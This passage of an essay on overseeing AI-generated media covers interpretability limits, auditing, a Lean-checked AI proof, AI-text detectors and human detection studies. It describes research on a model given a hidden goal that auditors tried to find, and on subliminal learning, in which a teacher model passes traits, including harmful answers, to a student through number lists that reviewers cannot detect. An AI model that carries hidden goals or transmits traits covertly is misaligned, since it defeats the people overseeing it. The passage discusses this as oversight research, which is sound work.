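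A reader could not have learned this from the couplet alone, and it shows that the model's processing is not always limited to the next token. It is also evidence against a strong version of Fazi's claim, since at least some of the model's internal features match words and concepts that people use. The evidence is not decisive, because a label such as "rabbit" summarises only the examples that somebody examined, and the feature may also respond to other things.

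The researchers got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this does not show that the method explains a quarter of what Claude does. The published examples are successes, and even their graphs contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If an important connection starts at an error node, the researchers know that something mattered but not what it was.

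Reading what a model writes about its own reasoning is becoming less of an alternative, because models increasingly solve problems without readable reasoning.

### What has improved by 2026

Anyone with suitable computers can now trace a model whose weights are public, using free software such as circuit-tracer or *CLT-Forge* (2026), so the method no longer depends on Anthropic's staff. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to a diffusion model that makes images, and one of its graphs shows which earlier features activate a feature for cat eyes. A similar graph might be a first step in explaining why a model added a stray human hand to an image.

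However, each of these graphs covers one feature at one layer, one position in the picture and one step of noise removal. A model with 50 layers that takes 20 steps to make a picture with 4,000 positions would have 4 million combinations, each with its own active features. A researcher would have to guess which few of them explain the hand.

Researchers who study text face similar choices because of size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) restricts its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs fit poorly into computer memory, and then removes weak ones to make the graphs readable. Each omitted feature is unlikely to matter much, but their combined effect is harder to dismiss, and an overseer looking for a rare fault may care about the influences that the researchers removed.

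Developers who update a model may not need to explain all of it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that show only how the updated model's computation differs from the original model's. This is promising for oversight, because a newspaper that has used one version for a year mainly wants to know what the next version does differently. But the graphs leave the original model's computation unexplained, and a language model that judged the learned features found some uninterpretable.

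As of 2026, researchers can sometimes find out why a model produced a particular word, and they are starting to do the same for parts of pictures, so it is wrong to call every learned model impenetrable. But these methods are so far little help to someone responsible for thousands of items a day, because nobody can trace more than a few of them.

### Doing without an explanation

Three replies to the argument from opacity are meant to show that people can oversee models without fully understanding them. One is that outsiders need better access, which independent audits would provide. A 2025 experiment by Anthropic supports this. The company planted a hidden goal in a model and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data discovered the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

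But the successful teams knew that something was wrong, and they found it partly by searching the training data. Their success shows that access is valuable, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can follow the model's reasoning. An auditor with every file from Google could learn whether the software had changed the cat prompt and how often Gemini adds stray hands. To explain why it added this one, the auditor would need interpretability tools, with all their gaps. The audit would also apply to only one version of the model, which the company may soon replace.

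Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended another reply in 2018, under the name of computational reliabilism. They accept that simulations are essentially opaque but argue that people can still be justified in trusting the results. They build on an idea of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

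- tests that the program does its mathematics correctly and that its results match the world
- checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

People rely on such evidence outside computing too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. The reply succeeds wherever somebody can compare many results with the truth, as weather forecasters do every day. To make that comparison, a newspaper has to call the people quoted in its generated articles, which is work it hoped to save by generating them. Short stories and songs have no agreed measure of quality to check them against.

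A good track record, like a random sample, shows how often a model makes mistakes but not which items contain them. It also shows little about how the model will perform in new conditions. Two models might write equally accurate articles about schools for different reasons, and only one might stay accurate when writing about the company that built it. An explanation of how each model works could reveal the difference in advance.

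The remaining reply is that human authors are opaque too. Nobody can trace the activity in a reporter's brain, and people are often wrong about their own reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, none mentioned its position. Claude did something similar when it described schoolbook addition after using another method. Editors oversee reporters despite this opacity by asking for notes and sources, and they can ask a model for sources too.

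This reply is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete explanation of a model before using it. Models are in one respect easier to study than people, because researchers can rerun the same model with one feature suppressed. But the reply is a weaker reason to treat models and people alike. Editors have a lifetime of experience with how people misunderstand, exaggerate and lie, and much of it may not carry over to a model. Reporters at forty newspapers also have different blind spots. If all forty papers use the same model, they share its blind spots, and none of them can catch the resulting errors by reading the others.

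### A proof that computers can check and people cannot yet read

Mathematics provides the clearest case of trust without understanding. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In one equivalent form, if π(x) is the number of primes up to *x* and li(x) is a standard estimate of that number, then for some constant *C* and all *x* from 2 upwards

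|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x

Alpöge published the proof only in Lean, a programming language in which every step of an argument must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof has about 17 million lines, so at ten seconds per line, one person would need about 27 working years to read it once. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written checking program accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

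The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and it already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. The certificate answers four questions:

| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had examined the statement in Mathlib |
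| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people who compiled it on their own machines |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two independent comparison programs |
| Is every step valid? | Several checking programs, written in different languages |

Only the first of the four questions required people to read mathematics, and that text was short. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the questions eight days before the proof appeared. Oversight of a single item works best this way, with people setting the standard in advance and machines applying it to every line.

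People understood much less about why the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how far mathematicians have "digested" them. One, about the motion of an ideal fluid, has a readable write-up. Another, about fluids with friction, has a clear strategy but needs a properly written paper. The Riemann proof is the least digested. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

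Outsiders soon worked out the rough structure of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and finds that the difficulty lies in a single estimate, while the steps from the estimate to the hypothesis are well understood. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, the guide still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses to explain the central inequality, though the Lean proof itself has no such gaps.

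The proof did not need to be so long. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and Rubinstein reports that it passed all the checks. At ten seconds per line, reading it would take 26 working days instead of 27 years. Dense mathematics takes far longer than that to understand, but a specialist could at least attempt the shorter version, while nobody could have read the original in a reasonable time. This is a reason not to assume that a proof must be opaque because its first draft is.

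People can also read a proof that hasn't been verified. Alpöge's code was verified before anybody could read it. On the day he released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

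A model can write a readable proof and then translate it into Lean for checking, but Lean may accept the translation even when the readable proof is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with a wrong proof. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), in its Lean version, and Lean accepted that version.

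The same researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's much longer proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the written version states a stronger bound than the nearest Lean result proves. The researchers say only that the Lean check does not show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. In any medium where people read an explanation while a machine checks something else, the explanation needs its own check.

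A correct answer without an explanation is also worth less to mathematicians than it may seem. In September 2026, before anyone had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Computational fluid dynamics is already mature, so a solution would hardly change how people model the weather. Much of the problem's value lies in the methods people develop while working on it.

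Most media have nothing comparable to Lean, which works because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly and fixed rules decide whether each step of a proof is valid. Programmers can sometimes prove properties of generated software in a similar way. A program can check the figures in a newspaper article against a table, but no fixed rules decide whether a quotation is genuine, a summary is fair, or a song is good.

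### Traits that readers cannot see

Understanding everything a text says may not be enough to oversee it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on those lists, and it sometimes acquires the trait.

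In one of the original experiments, the trait was a love of owls. Cloud and colleagues kept only the teacher's responses that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, and trained a student on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 12% of its answers before this training and in more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no comparable rise.

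A more worrying version used a teacher trained to write insecure computer code, which can also make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for control students. Traits also passed through computer code and written solutions to mathematics problems. The language models that the researchers tested could not reliably detect the traits in the data.

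A reviewer who read every list would have found nothing to object to, because each list was just what it appeared to be. No sample would be large enough, since reviewers would recognise none of the defects. A statistical pattern across thousands of lists carries the trait, and it affects only a model that learns from them.

The effect is less mysterious than it sounds if teacher and student start as the same model. Suppose both begin with weights θ, and the teacher's trait amounts to a small change εΔ in those weights, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε its size. On a given set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately εJΔ, where the matrix J describes how those outputs respond to changes in the weights. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by

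ηεJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's direction Δ gives ηε‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. To first order, the student therefore moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. It covers one small step, so it does not guarantee that a trait will appear after ordinary training, which takes many steps.

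If this explanation is right, the effect should weaken when teacher and student start from different models, and in the experiments it mostly disappeared. So an article written by one company's model is unlikely to pass on hidden traits in this way to a model that another company built from scratch. The experiments also trained students on large amounts of data from a single teacher, whereas a model that learns from the web gets a mixture from many sources. Cloud and colleagues did not test news articles or stories.

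The training method may matter as well. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adjusts a model by training a small set of added weights. That would make the effect less of a concern for models that developers train in other ways. But some of the most reliable results came from OpenAI models that researchers could train only through the company's own service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service adjusts the models, so the paper concentrates on models with public weights. The company's secrecy keeps outsiders from settling whether LoRA also explains the results from OpenAI's models.

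Developers can reduce the risk even if they cannot see the pattern. If they record which model generated their training data, they can avoid training a student on the output of a teacher built from the same starting weights, or test the student for the teacher's known faults. They cannot take either precaution with text of unknown origin.

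## How much media is machine-generated, and how much of it people meet

Text of unknown origin makes up a growing share of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of the pages a web crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds.

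### Sampling the web

Common Crawl, a nonprofit, scans the public web roughly once a month and publishes the results. An average scan holds about 1.6 billion pages with at least 500 characters (about 80 English words) of text. Running a detector on all of them would cost far too much, so Visokay and colleagues sampled pages from 71 scans made between January 2019 and August 2026. Their final sample had 5,118,347 pages from about 506,000 sites.

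A random sample of pages would have contained too few from the few hundred most important sites, which hold only a small part of the web's pages. They therefore ranked sites by PageRank, which measures how central a site is in the network of links. A link from a high-scoring site raises a site's score more than a link from a low-scoring one. The score can be read as the share of time that someone clicking links at random would spend on the site.

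The researchers divided this ranking into six tiers. They took all of the roughly 900 sites in the top tier, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and drew sites at random from the others. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of all sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The researchers then drew random pages from each selected site and weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the web.

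| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with generated or edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 23.6% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |

The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The two least central tiers hold 71% of the pages and account for 79% of the increase since the end of 2021. The share rose by 24 points in those tiers, compared with 16 in the other four. The gap between central and obscure sites remains among pages of the same language, length and type of address.

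### How AI detectors work

Visokay and colleagues used two detectors that work on different principles. One, Open Pangram, is a classifier. Its developer further trained a small language model on texts of known origin, some written by people and others edited or generated by models. The classifier learned which patterns of wording distinguish the two groups. It gives each text a score between 0 (fully human) and 1 (fully machine-generated), and the user chooses the score at which to flag a text.

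The classifier works without a list of suspicious phrases, but some of the patterns it detects are easy to see. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, counted a few of them on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Long dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled.

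The other detector, Binoculars, needs no texts of known origin. It uses two language models to measure how predictable a text is. The first model reads the text and gives a probability *p* to each token *x* that actually comes next. Its average surprise over *n* tokens is

S = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

If "approve" had a probability of 0.5 and "reject" 0.2, as in the earlier sentence about the council, "reject" would be more surprising. Generated text tends to have low surprise because models mostly produce tokens to which models assign a high probability.

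But a weather report is easier to predict than a poem, whoever wrote it. Binoculars therefore also calculates *E*, the first model's average surprise if the second model chose the next token at each point. It flags a text if the ratio *S*/*E* is low. Suppose a poem has an *S* of 6 and an *E* of 5. Its ratio is 1.2, which suggests a human author. A generated poem with the same *E* might have an *S* of 4.5, for a ratio of 0.9. A weather report with an *S* of 2.4 and an *E* of 2 would also have a ratio of 1.2, although it is much more predictable than the first poem.

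The detectors Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught about 72% of the generated English texts in a large benchmark of texts whose origin is known. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, while Binoculars flagged 34%. Open Pangram caught only 36% of generated texts in other languages, and Binoculars caught 15%, so the researchers did not use Binoculars on non-English pages.

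### Correcting for the detectors' errors

Researchers who want the share in a whole collection can subtract such errors with the formula given earlier. If a detector flags 12% of pages, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the true share is

(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. If the false positive rate were really 1%, the same 12% would correspond to a true share of more than 12%.

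Visokay and colleagues measured the false positive rate by running the detectors on pages from before 2022, when hardly any text on the web came from a language model. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written texts in a benchmark, but it flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. These seem to be false alarms, because the company's stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of the 20,100 old pages it checked, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

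The researchers had to measure Open Pangram's sensitivity on benchmarks because nobody knows which web pages are generated. They left out texts from a collection that the developer had used to train it. Including those texts would have raised its apparent sensitivity on generated English from about 73% to 90% and lowered the final estimate by roughly a fifth.

A statistical model estimated the true shares together with false positive rates that could vary with a page's language, length, type of address and centrality. It gave a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026.

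This interval understates the uncertainty. If a detector flagged 5% of pages before 2022 and flags 12% now, the true share may have risen from zero to 8%. But the false positive rate might instead have risen to 12%, for example because websites changed their templates, and we can't tell from old pages which of these happened. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, changing the model's other settings gives shares between 22.3% and 24.2%. When they let the false positive rate drift from scan to scan in a small pilot, the final share ranged from 9% to 22%, with a decline towards the end.

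Binoculars, the second detector, did much worse on web pages than on benchmarks, and the researchers call it close to uninformative. In recent scans it confirmed only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the estimate rests mostly on Open Pangram. The large rise since 2022 is still hard to doubt, because a version of the model with no real growth fitted the data far worse and required Open Pangram to be worse than chance on English. The 24% figure and the acceleration since January 2025 are less certain. A larger sample would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from judging whether each page is machine-generated.

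The correction also doesn't show which flags are wrong. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Knowing the share of generated stories among all submissions would do little to help the judges decide this case.

### Why other counts differ

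Other studies have examined different kinds of text. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers newly published English articles, while Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center sampled English web pages of any age. Russell and colleagues audited newspapers. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) covers new encyclopedia entries, and *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) covers 51 Reddit communities.

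| Source | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-generated | Early 2026 | About 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
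| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, partly or fully AI-generated | Summer 2025 | About 9% |
| Brooks and colleagues | New English Wikipedia articles | 2024 | Over 5% |
| La Cava and colleagues | Long Reddit comments, highest share in any community and month | 2022–2024 | About 8% |

Much of the spread in these estimates arises because some count old pages along with new ones. Pew Research Center's figures of 35% and 10% come from the same scan, but the 35% covers only pages dated after November 2022. The 35% figure is also less reliable, because Pew could find a publication date for only 10% to 15% of pages, and those pages are not a random sample.

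Graphite found that the generated share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, but has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the generated share of all pages was still rising. The age of pages also helps explain this difference. If a web of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them generated, the generated share of all pages will be 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three, even though the share among new pages stays at 50%.

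In this example, however, the rise slows every year, while Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. Their earlier period includes 2023, when few new pages were generated, which explains part of the difference. The rest might come from pages that are not articles, site owners rewriting old pages with a model, or false alarms that the correction missed.

The share of machine-generated text also varies with the kind of writing. Many companies publish generated articles to attract visitors from search engines, and Graphite includes these in its count. Newspapers have editors, though Russell and colleagues found more AI use at small local papers, in certain ownership groups, and on topics such as weather and technology. On Reddit, the machine-generated share peaked at 6.3% in a community for science questions and 1.3% in the one for politics. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people who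 come to argue want to express their own views.

Their Reddit figures are low partly because they counted a comment only if the detector was at least 99% confident and only if the comment had at least 250 tokens, which excluded about three-quarters of the 38 million comments they had collected. The data end in December 2024, so they are weak evidence about Reddit today.

Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% for English pages are the hardest figures to reconcile, since both groups ran Open Pangram on the same archive one month apart. Pew used settings that flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and did not correct for missed pages. If the detector catches 72% of generated pages, that correction would raise Pew's 10% to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with too little of it. They calculate that without this step, the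 same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. Some of the gap remains unexplained, because Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

Graphite's estimate of 50% could be too low. The firm averaged the results of three detectors, each of which missed fewer than 2% of its test articles on average. But Graphite had generated those articles itself from short summaries, without human editing. Figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that Pangram 4 missed about 13% on the more varied benchmark they used. If Graphite's detectors missed 13% of machine-generated articles on the web, the true share would be about 57%.

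Agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Graphite, Pew, Russell and colleagues, and Visokay and colleagues all relied at least partly on detectors from Pangram. All four would undercount any kind of generated text that those detectors tend to miss.

### Uploads and listening

Music shows how much the supply of machine-generated media can differ from people's exposure to it. AI-generated tracks made up roughly 10% of daily uploads to the streaming service Deezer in January 2025 and 18% that April, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Their share had reached about 44% by April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). In June, it exceeded half of all uploads on peak days. These figures include only fully generated tracks, not songs for which a musician used a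 model for the lyrics or one instrument.

By Deezer's own figures, its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. If those rates are right, correcting for the errors would change a flagged share of 50% only to 50.1%. The detector works by finding inaudible traces that each music model leaves in the sound, so it may do worse on a new model whose traces it has not yet learned.

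Fully generated tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, mostly from bots playing the tracks to collect royalties. As few as 15 to 45 of every 10,000 streams on Deezer may therefore be of a generated track that a person chose to play.

Deezer attributes the low share partly to its own decision not to recommend these tracks, so the share may be higher on services that do. Still, the gap makes the volume look more manageable. Listening to every new track would take hundreds of full-time reviewers, but there is far less to review if they wait until a track has found a real audience. Waiting leaves the first listeners unprotected, which is acceptable for a dull song but much less so for a cloned voice in a fake emergency message.

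People seem to underestimate how much AI-generated music is in their playlists. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of 6,672 streaming users in eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer also checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and found at least one such track in nearly 57% of them.

The two percentages in Deezer's announcement come from different groups, though it presents them as if they described the same people. Nobody asked the new subscribers what they believed, and people who bring their playlists along when they switch services may have larger collections than most. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their playlists, because 74% and 57% add up to 31 points more than 100%. That would be a substantial minority, but less than the announcement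 suggests.

Most people could have at least one AI-generated track even if such tracks were a tiny share of what they play. If 1 track in 500 were AI-generated and each person had 400 tracks, about 55% of people (1 − 0.998⁴⁰⁰) would have at least one.

### Where readers meet generated text

There is no equally direct measure of how much generated text people read. PageRank is a rough substitute because central sites attract more visits, and these sites have less generated text. The tier figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that someone clicking links at random would find generated or edited text on roughly 16% to 21% of pages, although 24% of all pages contain it. People do not click at random, however, and many reach pages through a search engine.

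Search engines seem to filter out more machine-generated articles. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) describes another Graphite study, from October 2025, which found that people wrote 86% of the articles that appeared in Google Search. Graphite thinks the generated share of new articles stopped growing because generated articles do poorly in search. But Google also shows articles from before ChatGPT, which may partly explain why generated articles make up only 14% of those in search but 50% of new ones.

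On Reddit, by contrast, readers did not pass over generated comments. La Cava and colleagues compared comments from the same community and month, and found that generated ones received about as many net upvotes as human ones, and in a few cases more. Machine-generated media therefore does not always get a low share of exposure. The share seems to be low where uploaders flood a service with items nobody asked for, but not where a person posts a generated answer in a conversation.

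### Quality, influence and private use

None of these counts measures quality. Brooks and colleagues had to examine the flagged Wikipedia articles to find that they were typically worse than others and often promoted their own authors. Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI-edited whether a model corrected a doctor's grammar or rewrote a sales pitch. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are now written partly by a person and partly by a model. A detector cannot show who chose or checked the claims in such an article.

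It is just as hard to judge influence from a count of AI-generated texts. Russell and colleagues examined 45,000 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. These were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as news articles in the same papers, and prominent public figures had signed many of the flagged pieces. One such piece may have more influence than thousands of pages that nobody visits, but a count gives it the same weight as any one of those pages. When the researchers checked 200 flagged newspaper articles by hand, they found that 96.5% of the writers had not disclosed any use of AI.

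Crawlers also miss a lot of writing. They cannot reach apps or pages behind a login, and many social networks block them. Detectors are unreliable on short posts. The largest omission is probably private chatbot use. About half of American adults say they use chatbots, and 24% say they do so daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Users probably read the replies they request, but almost none of those replies appear on public pages, so a person who rarely visits a generated web page may still read a lot of generated text every day.

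## Experiments on whether people can recognise machine-generated media

Most readers and viewers have no detector and must judge for themselves whether a person or a machine made an item. To measure how well they do this, researchers show people a mix of human-made and machine-generated items, usually half of each, and ask which is which. Someone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

### What the reviews found

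The meta-analysis *As good as chance* combined 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in total, on deepfakes, which are AI-generated content made to look or sound real. A meta-analysis pools separate results into an average, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones, and gives an interval to show how uncertain that average is. The searches for papers ended in October 2024, so the findings now mostly describe how well people recognised the output of older models.

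| Medium | Number of results | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62% | 38% to 83% |
| Images | 18 | 53% | 42% to 65% |
| Text | 15 | 52% | 37% to 66% |
| Video | 26 | 57% | 48% to 67% |
| All | 67 | 56% | 49% to 62% |

The meta-analysis's conclusion that people perform at chance level in all four media is too strong. Every interval includes 50%, but the one for audio is so wide that the true average could be worse than guessing or fairly good, and we cannot tell from the table which medium is hardest. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and got 56.1%, almost the same as the overall figure above, but concluded that people do better than chance. The two reviews differ much more on certainty than on performance. Either way the skill is slight, since a person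 who recognised 12% of the items and guessed the rest would also score 56%.

*As good as chance* separately estimates that people have only a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. That could be consistent with an accuracy of 56% if people call most items real. Someone who catches 39% of the fakes and accepts 72% of the genuine items is right about 56% of the time.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026. Ramos did not pool their results because the studies differed so much, with tasks ranging from restaurant reviews to radiology reports. Of 34 accuracy estimates, eight were clearly above chance (50%) and one was clearly below. All three estimates for voices were clearly above chance, as were three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

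This count somewhat understates how well people did, because Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of people in each study and ignored how many items each person judged. For example, two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme identified generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two people, the interval starts at about 33%, so their result doesn't count as clearly above chance.

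In one small study in the review, women chatted by text with a partner who could be a person or a chatbot. Those who knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot were right about which it was 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The study is especially relevant to everyday life because nearly all the other experiments tell participants to look for machine-generated items, a warning that people scrolling through a feed don't get.

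### Recent pictures and videos

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated video clips, all without sound. Participants could replay each clip as often as they liked. They were right 60% of the time overall, but their accuracy depended heavily on how the clip was made.

| Kind of clip | Origin | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | A model animated a still picture | 79% |
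| Real footage | A camera recorded it | 64% |
| Extended footage | A model widened the frame of a real video | 49% |
| Text-to-video | A model made the whole clip from a written prompt | 43% |

These results don't show that animated pictures are easy to spot in general. The researchers mostly used a different model for each method, with Google's Veo 3 for text-to-video, so the gap may reflect the models rather than the methods. They also used only six clips of each generated kind. Extended clips have real footage in the middle, so a viewer who calls one real is partly right.

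Larger experiments give similar averages. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues tested 973 American adults on everyday scenes, with generated clips from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants' accuracy was 62.5%. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that reviewers correctly judged 60.3% of the generated clips and 71.9% of the real clips of disasters and other emergencies, with "uncertain" counted as a wrong answer.

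Whether people recognise a machine-generated picture can depend more on the generator than on anything about the viewer. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food, and used six models to imitate them. The 136 participants recognised 93% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus as machine-generated, but only 51% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The overall accuracy of 64.8% averages easy and nearly impossible cases, so it would fall if more people used the stronger generators.

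Results also differ because researchers select their fakes differently. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study of 50,444 people who correctly identified 76% of synthetic photographs and 74% of authentic ones. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found an accuracy of 54%, but had generated each portrait several times with Midjourney and kept the most convincing version. A forger would do the same, so Pavão's figure is a reasonable guide to deliberate deception but a poor guide to pictures people post without trying to fool anybody.

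It is unclear whether more time helps people recognise machine-generated pictures. Pavão's participants did better when they looked for longer, but in Tan and colleagues' study the fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%. Neither study assigned viewing times, so the slower answers may have been less accurate because people took longer on harder pictures.

Before starting, participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted on average that they would get 62% right, which was almost exactly their score. However, they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Participants who were too certain about individual clips were more likely to call clips human-made and more willing to share them, although the study cannot show that overconfidence causes sharing.

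### Doubting what is real

Accuracy scores don't distinguish between accepting a fake and rejecting something genuine. The second mistake becomes more common if people respond to generative models by trusting nothing.

Psychologists separate skill from suspicion with two numbers. Let *s* be the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate, and *z* the function that converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Then

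d′ = z(s) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(s) + z(f)]

A higher d′ means people are better at telling real and generated media apart. A negative *c* means they lean towards answering "AI", and a positive *c* means they lean towards "real". For example, a viewer who flags 69% of generated clips and 31% of real ones has a d′ of 1 and a *c* of 0. A viewer who flags 84% and 50% catches more generated clips, but only by flagging more clips of both kinds, so their d′ is still 1 and their *c* is −0.5.

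The values below come from three sets of published results. The last row is from *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026), which examines a Reddit community whose members debate whether posts are real.

| Source | Generated items flagged | Real items flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Tan and colleagues, photographs | 65% | 36% | 0.76 | −0.02 |
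| Elmas, Reddit community | 80% | 33% | 1.27 | −0.20 |

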